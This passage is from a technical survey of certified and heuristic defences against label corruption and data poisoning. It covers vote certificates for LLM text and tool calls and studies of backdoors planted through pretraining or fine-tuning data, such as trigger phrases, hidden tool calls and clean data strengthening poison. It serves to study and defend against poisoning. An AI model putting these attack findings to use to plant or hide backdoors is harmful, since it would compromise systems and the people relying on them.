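Their forward correction needs only ρ₁. To see why that can be enough, suppose accepted answers get a weight of ρ₁ and rejected ones −(1 − ρ₁), here 0.2 and −0.8. The average weight is then 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for correct answers and −0.75 for wrong ones. On average, training lowers the probability of wrong answers without directly changing that of correct ones, so probability shifts to the correct answers. Cai and colleagues report that both corrections improved reasoning under artificial and real checker errors, and that the forward version was more stable when errors were frequent.

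The harm from wrong rewards depends on what determines the errors. With the fixed rates above, correct answers still earn 0.75 more than wrong ones on average. Reinforcement learning responds to differences in reward, so even without correction the average update keeps its direction and shrinks to three quarters of its length. This helps explain how training can succeed with a poor checker.

The argument fails if the checker accepts wrong answers with a particular feature, such as a certain phrase. The model writes its own training examples, so it can learn to use the phrase more often, and the checker's error rate then rises during training. A correction that assumes fixed error rates does not remove the incentive to use the phrase. In this respect, a biased checker is more dangerous than a fixed set of comparisons with the same initial error rate.

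### Fixed features and full networks

Most of the proofs in this area assume that the features stay fixed and that the true reward, or the best policy, is linear in them. A developer could keep the features fixed by training only the last layer of a reward model, but cannot easily check the linearity. Tuning a whole language model changes the features at every step. The effect of a flipped label on the gradient then depends on the current parameters, so the impact scores that Yang and colleagues compute in advance would go out of date.

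Chowdhury and colleagues state a version of their theorem for smooth neural networks, but it contains an error term that remains however many comparisons the developer collects. Mandal and colleagues ran their simulations in a large grid world and left tests on language models to future work. The evidence that corrected losses help full networks comes from experiments with random flips, and the guarantees against flips chosen by an adversary mostly cover linear models.

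## Whether the guarantees survive in larger models

As a model grows, some guarantees require too much computation, while others require no more than before but become too weak to use. The table shows what grows with the model in each approach and the largest test mentioned so far, except for voting, whose tests come from work described below.

| Guarantee | What grows with the model | Largest test | Does the proof cover the test? |
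|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral filter on full gradients | Memory, up to 200 terabytes for a billion parameters | Linear models | Up to about 3% corruption |
| Spectral filter on sketches | Very little | BERT, 134 million parameters | No, too many clients were malicious |
| Output-layer gradient filter | J | ResNet-32 | It covers the gradient, not accuracy |
| Early stopping on clustered data | Nothing, but the network needs a minimum width | Four layers, 4.8 million parameters | No, it covers one hidden layer |
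| Random draw from all networks that fit | The error bound, in proportion to width | None, since nobody can run it | – |
| Exact certificates for wide networks | Nothing, and accuracy of the approximation improves | Infinitely wide networks on CIFAR10 | Yes, at infinite width |
| Parameter ranges through training | Computation, and slack at every step | A linear layer on frozen features | Yes |
| Corrected preference loss | The number of features | Llama-2-7B | No, it needs fixed features |
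| Vote among models with separate data | The number of models times the size of each | 500 models of 1 billion parameters, or 20 of 4 billion | Yes, if pretraining was clean |

The output-layer filter needs only the length of p − y, but its guarantee tends to weaken as models get wider because its bound, 4εJB, contains J, which tends to grow with width. The last layer of a network multiplies a vector of features by one row of weights per class, so the norm of the Jacobian is at least the Euclidean length of that vector. Many transformers keep each feature close to size 1, which gives a length of about 64 for 4,096 features. With ε = 0.01 and B = 1, the bound is then at least about 2.6. Clean gradients can grow for the same reason, so the filter need not perform worse on a large model, but the guarantee allows training to end at a larger gradient.

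Exact certificates suit wide networks, but Gosch and colleagues point out that the method that made them fast enough for large data sets also lowers accuracy on clean data. Voting is therefore the only approach in the table with a certificate for models of a billion parameters or more.

### Certificates for generated text

A vote certificate covers one prediction on one input, but a language model writes its answer token by token, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) worked out what a vote can still certify in this setting.

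Suppose 20 models vote on every token of a payment instruction, and the vote on the tenth token, the amount, would survive nine changed training examples if the first nine tokens stayed the same. If two changed examples can alter the third token, the models continue from a different text, and the certificate for the tenth no longer applies. The certificate must therefore use the smallest radius among all the tokens so far. If r changes cannot alter the first token, the models vote on the second given the same text, and the same reasoning applies to each later token.

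Ghitu and Wicker call this property stability, meaning that no token changes. It is often stricter than a user needs, because many different texts are equally harmless. Their other property, validity, means that an adversary cannot make the models produce a particular harmful output.

For example, 20 models might begin their reply to a dangerous request with "Sorry" (8 votes), "I" (7), "Unfortunately" (4) and "Sure" (1). One changed example can replace "Sorry" with "I", so the first token has no certified stability. But to make "Sure" win, an adversary must change five votes, three from "Sorry" and two from "I", which leaves "Sure" with six and the others with at most five. The validity certificate therefore covers four changes.

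To certify a whole harmful phrase, the method gives the models the beginning of the phrase and calculates how many changes would make them continue it. Ghitu and Wicker again take the smallest radius, which is cautious because an adversary who wants the complete phrase has to win every vote.

#### Tool calls

Their largest experiment concerned software agents, which act by calling external tools. They split 50,000 examples of tool calls into 500 parts of 100 and tuned a one-billion-parameter model, OLMo-2-1B, on each part using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The certificates cover more than label corruption because the adversary may also change an example's inputs.

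In the median test case, the certificate guaranteed that changing up to 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, could not make the ensemble call a different valid tool. The ensemble chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before tuning.

A radius of 249 is close to the maximum possible with 500 votes, so the models must have been nearly unanimous in half of the test cases. Some of that agreement presumably comes from their common starting point, which 100 examples can change only slightly. A model that ignored its tuning data completely would have an unlimited radius. The rise in accuracy shows that tuning did have an effect, but a third of the predictions were still wrong, and the median radius covers both right and wrong predictions.

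On one graphics processor, the 500 models ran in turn, so an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running them in parallel would cut this to 0.3 seconds but would not reduce the total computation. Tuning only the last three layers made the ensemble about six times faster, because the models could share the earlier layers' output, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate to 163.

Distillation could remove the need to run several models for each token. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) tuned separate models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on data from different suppliers, generated new training answers from what the models agreed on, and trained a single student on those answers. The student kept most of the benefit, but it has no certificate. It would have one if no r changes could alter any of its training answers. That condition is far from being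 met for whole answers, as the next results show.

#### Preference tuning

Ghitu and Wicker also split Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers into 20 parts and used DPO to tune three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on them. The table gives the average number of tokens they could certify, with the range across the three models. The run-off vote adds a second round between the two leading tokens. The collective certificate covers many prompts at once and counts how many an adversary can spoil with a single set of changes.

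| Certificate | r = 1 | r = 3 | r = 5 | r = 7 | r = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability, plain vote | 5.8–6.3 | 2.6–3.5 | 1.3–2.1 | 0.6–1.2 | 0.3–0.5 |
| Stability, run-off vote | 8.0–8.3 | 5.9–7.7 | 3.2–4.5 | 1.7–2.7 | 0.8–1.3 |
| Validity, one prompt | 20.5–25.4 | 19.1–23.9 | 18.5–21.8 | 13.1–14.7 | 8.2–9.2 |
| Validity, collective | 25.6–26.6 | 24.9–25.9 | 24.3–25.0 | 23.2–24.2 | 21.2–22.9 |

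Even with one changed example, the models are guaranteed to keep only about eight tokens unchanged. The validity figures are much better, but they cover only one specified harmful answer per prompt, and an adversary could aim for another. The budgets are also tiny, since nine comparisons are less than 0.01% of the roughly 160,000 in the full data set.

In a separate test, about 10% of the comparisons were poisoned so that a harmless question at the end of a prompt would make the model mention a chosen company, person or topic. At the higher of two sampling temperatures, the attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time with a single model and at most 5.7% of the time with an ensemble. No certificate accounts for that drop, because every part of the training data contained hundreds of poisoned comparisons. The models in the ensemble may have learned less of everything, since each trained for only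 250 steps while the single model trained for 5,000. A single model trained for 250 steps on one part would have been a useful baseline.

All these certificates assume clean pretraining. The models in an ensemble start from the same pretrained weights, so they could all inherit a hidden behaviour that decides the vote. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that backdoors planted only in pretraining data survived clean tuning, more strongly in larger models. Extending the certificate to pretraining would mean pretraining every model in the ensemble separately.

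### A fraction or a number of examples

Certificates are stated in terms of the number of changed examples, while most of the theorems about gradients and risk use the corrupted fraction ε. The difference matters for large models because their training sets keep growing. Each year this means more work for an adversary who must corrupt 0.1% of the data, but not for one who needs only a fixed number of examples.

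Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. They poisoned each training set with documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. At every model size, 250 such documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

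Similarly, in fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples an attack needed. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, with a backdoor that adds hidden tool calls. The share of poisoned data predicted very little about whether the model learned the backdoor. The model never learned it from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data, but it often did from about 1,000.

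Souly and colleagues tested only simple backdoors and did not test whether these survive the safety training that normally follows pretraining. Further pretraining on clean data slowly weakened one of the backdoors. Still, the pattern is strong enough that a developer should not rely on a large data set to dilute the effect of a few hundred bad documents.

#### When clean data makes poison stronger

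Adding clean data can even help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, showed this with a small classifier for handwritten digits. They put a white patch in the corner of 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". The training set also contained correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. After training, the network classified only 9.8% of test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as "7" when the patch was added to them. This figure rose to 60.5% when the training set also included 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch. Adding the same number of images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it to 6.2%, so the amount of data did not cause the rise.

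The extra images tell the patch and the digits apart. Without them, the network can put the label "7" down to the digit shapes, the patch or both. With them, only the patch predicts the "7". Clarke and colleagues describe this with a regression model in which the strength of the backdoor is

1/(1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples and q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c express how readily the model attributes the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With their illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, a set of 5,000 poisoned examples gives a strength of 0.03 alone and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples.

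An experiment with a language model of 8 billion parameters came close to this. Clarke and colleagues trained it on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a model instructed to answer in German, with the name "Michael" in every prompt. The trained model never answered in German. After they mixed in 100,000 ordinary lists whose prompts had other names or none, it answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael. The regression model leaves out a good deal, including that enough poisoned data can work without any clean data.

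A developer who tests each batch of data separately could approve a batch that becomes harmful when combined with the rest of the data. Vote certificates do not have this weakness because they assume that a single changed example can flip a model's vote, whatever else is in that model's part of the training data.

#### What this means for label corruption

These attackers do more than change labels. Souly and colleagues' attacker writes whole documents. Clarke and colleagues' digits have wrong labels, but someone also had to draw the patch, and in their experiments with number lists the effect disappeared when they removed the name from the prompts. An adversary who can change only labels cannot insert a trigger into the training inputs, but might use a feature that is already there, for example by mislabelling only scans with a particular hospital's stamp. Correctly labelled scans without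 the stamp could then strengthen the association. This extension of the result is plausible, but these experiments did not test it.

The findings also don't contradict the theorems that use ε. If an adversary changes 250 labels while the data set grows, the shift in the average gradient and the bound on that shift both shrink. The average gives no weight to triggers that never appear in clean data. The fraction ε still appears to be the right measure of average damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the pretraining text of language models and found that the loss of quality on clean text grew roughly as a power of ε. The exponent and the constant multiplier both increased with model size, so the effect of a given share of corrupted text depended on the size of the model.

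For targeted damage, r is the better measure, and by that measure a larger data set helps the defender. The radius of a vote depends on the number of models and how well they agree. With ten times as much data, each model in an ensemble of 500 learns from ten times as many examples, and the ensemble can still certify up to 249 changes.

### The argument that large models cannot be secured

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues argue in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022) that no defence can make a large model both accurate and secure. Honest writers disagree with one another, and a minority of them can supply exactly the same data as a group of attackers. A training method therefore cannot exclude the attackers' data without also losing what such a minority knows. The problem is worse for larger models, because their advantage comes from learning rarer material, which few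 people supply.

They support the argument with a theorem about averages because training repeatedly averages gradients from many users. Suppose 1,000 users, one of them malicious, each supply a vector of length Δ along the same line, with 999 vectors pointing left and one pointing right. If the user whose vector points right is malicious, the average of the honest vectors is Δ to the left. If that user is honest and one of the others is malicious, the honest average is 2Δ/999 further to the right. The data are identical in both cases, so any estimate of the honest average is off by at least Δ/999 in at least one of them.

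El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect Δ to grow like the square root of the number of parameters. For a model with 10¹² parameters, Δ would be a million, the error about 1,000, and the squared error about a million.

The proof is correct, but the error of 1,000 comes from the assumption about Δ. For vectors of length one million, that is a relative error of 0.1%, the same as the share of malicious users. If gradients stay bounded as the model grows, the error does too. When only labels are corrupted, changing one label shifts that example's gradient by at most √2J. J may well grow with the model, but the theorem does not show that it grows as the square root of the number of parameters.

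The argument made by El-Mhamdi and colleagues depends more on disagreement among honest users. They accept that learning can be made secure when honest users' data all come from the same distribution and each user supplies enough of it, and they note that people usually give the same label to the same image. In the corruption game, every example has a correct label by definition, so a photograph of a cat labelled "dog" is an error rather than a minority view. Preference labels are closer to the situation they describe, because two honest annotators can prefer different answers.

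#### How much an attacker gains from the inputs

*The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) gives a stronger reason to worry that larger models are easier to poison. It studies linear and logistic regression trained with two standard robust averages, the geometric median and the mean of clipped gradients. If the number of parameters is at least 169 times the square of the ratio of honest to poisoned examples, attackers can make training stop at any parameters they choose. When 1% of the examples are poisoned, this threshold is about 1.7 million parameters.

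In high dimensions, the gradient from a random honest example is almost perpendicular to the direction in which the model should move, so each example contributes very little. An attacker who can design inputs can make every poisoned gradient point in the same direction. At this size, the theorem as stated needs about 150 billion honest examples, although Hoang explains how to adapt it to smaller sets.

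An adversary who changes only labels has no such advantage, because the inputs, and therefore the directions of the gradients, are no better aimed than the honest ones. Hoang suggests that label flips are less harmful by a factor of the square root of the number of parameters, which is 1,300 here. The advantage may partly return if the attacker can intervene during training. In *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, the attacker chooses new flips in every epoch to turn the current gradient away from the honest one, which someone who corrupts a data set once, before training, cannot do.

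#### What remains of the argument

A secure method also does not have to estimate an average gradient. A partition ensemble can outvote some of its models even if an adversary controls them completely. But it also loses rare facts, as El-Mhamdi and colleagues predict. A fact that appears in only one of 500 parts reaches one model, and the other 499 outvote it. More generally, if a prediction would survive any r changes to the training data, the model cannot have learned it from r or fewer examples alone. Certified security therefore conflicts with knowledge of rare things in a model of any size. The conflict is limited to rare things, which is a much weaker conclusion than the paper's title suggests.

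### A small classifier on trusted features

The alternative is to freeze the large model and use the untrusted labels only to train a simple classifier on its features. An adversary who corrupts the labels then cannot change the large model, so the guarantee has to cover only the classifier. Such classifiers can be very accurate for photographs.

The argument that gave 2ε for the classifier with the fewest disagreements also gives a risk bound of e + ε plus the sampling term for a trained classifier that disagrees with a fraction e of the given labels. The user can measure e after training, so using this bound doesn't require finding the best classifier, which may be computationally intractable.

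With 50 features, two classes and 8 bits per weight, the sampling term for 50,000 images is about 0.053. If up to 5% of the labels may be wrong and the classifier disagrees with 6% of all the labels, its risk is at most 16.3%. With 1,000 features and ten classes, the sampling term alone is about 0.75. The bound is therefore useful only if a few features are enough to classify the images well. Similarly, in Hoang's experiments on images of digits and clothing, using fewer features gave attackers less to exploit but also limited what the classifier could express.

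If the adversary can change only a few labels, a held-out set gives a bound that does not depend on the network's size. Suppose someone decides in advance to train on 25,000 images and test on another 25,000, with fixed random seeds. The images fall into ten classes, and an adversary who sees everything changes up to 50 labels. There are about e⁴⁶⁸ ways to change the training labels, so training has at most that many possible outcomes, even if the network has a trillion parameters.

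Treating these outcomes as a finite class gives a sampling term of 9.7 percentage points. The network's risk is then at most its measured disagreement with the held-out labels, plus 0.2 points for held-out labels the adversary may have changed, plus the sampling term. The sampling term rises to 27 points with 500 changes and to 69 with 5,000, which makes the bound useless. If the adversary had to change the training labels before anyone collected the held-out images, the sampling term would be 0.8 points for any number of changes. Like every bound on average error, this one does not rule out a hidden trigger or wrong answers on a rare subgroup.

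Both calculations require features that the adversary could not influence and that were not learned from the same images. This is realistic for photographs, as DINOv2 shows. El-Mhamdi and colleagues object that tuning a large model on a small reliable data set guarantees little about its behavior on other inputs. That objection is fair for a chatbot, which can receive almost any prompt, but weaker for a classifier whose inputs resemble its test set.

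The guarantees are also harder to extend to language models because, in pretraining text, every token is both the label for the tokens before it and part of the input for the tokens after it. An adversary who changes the labels therefore changes the inputs too, and can affect the features that the small classifier would have to rely on.
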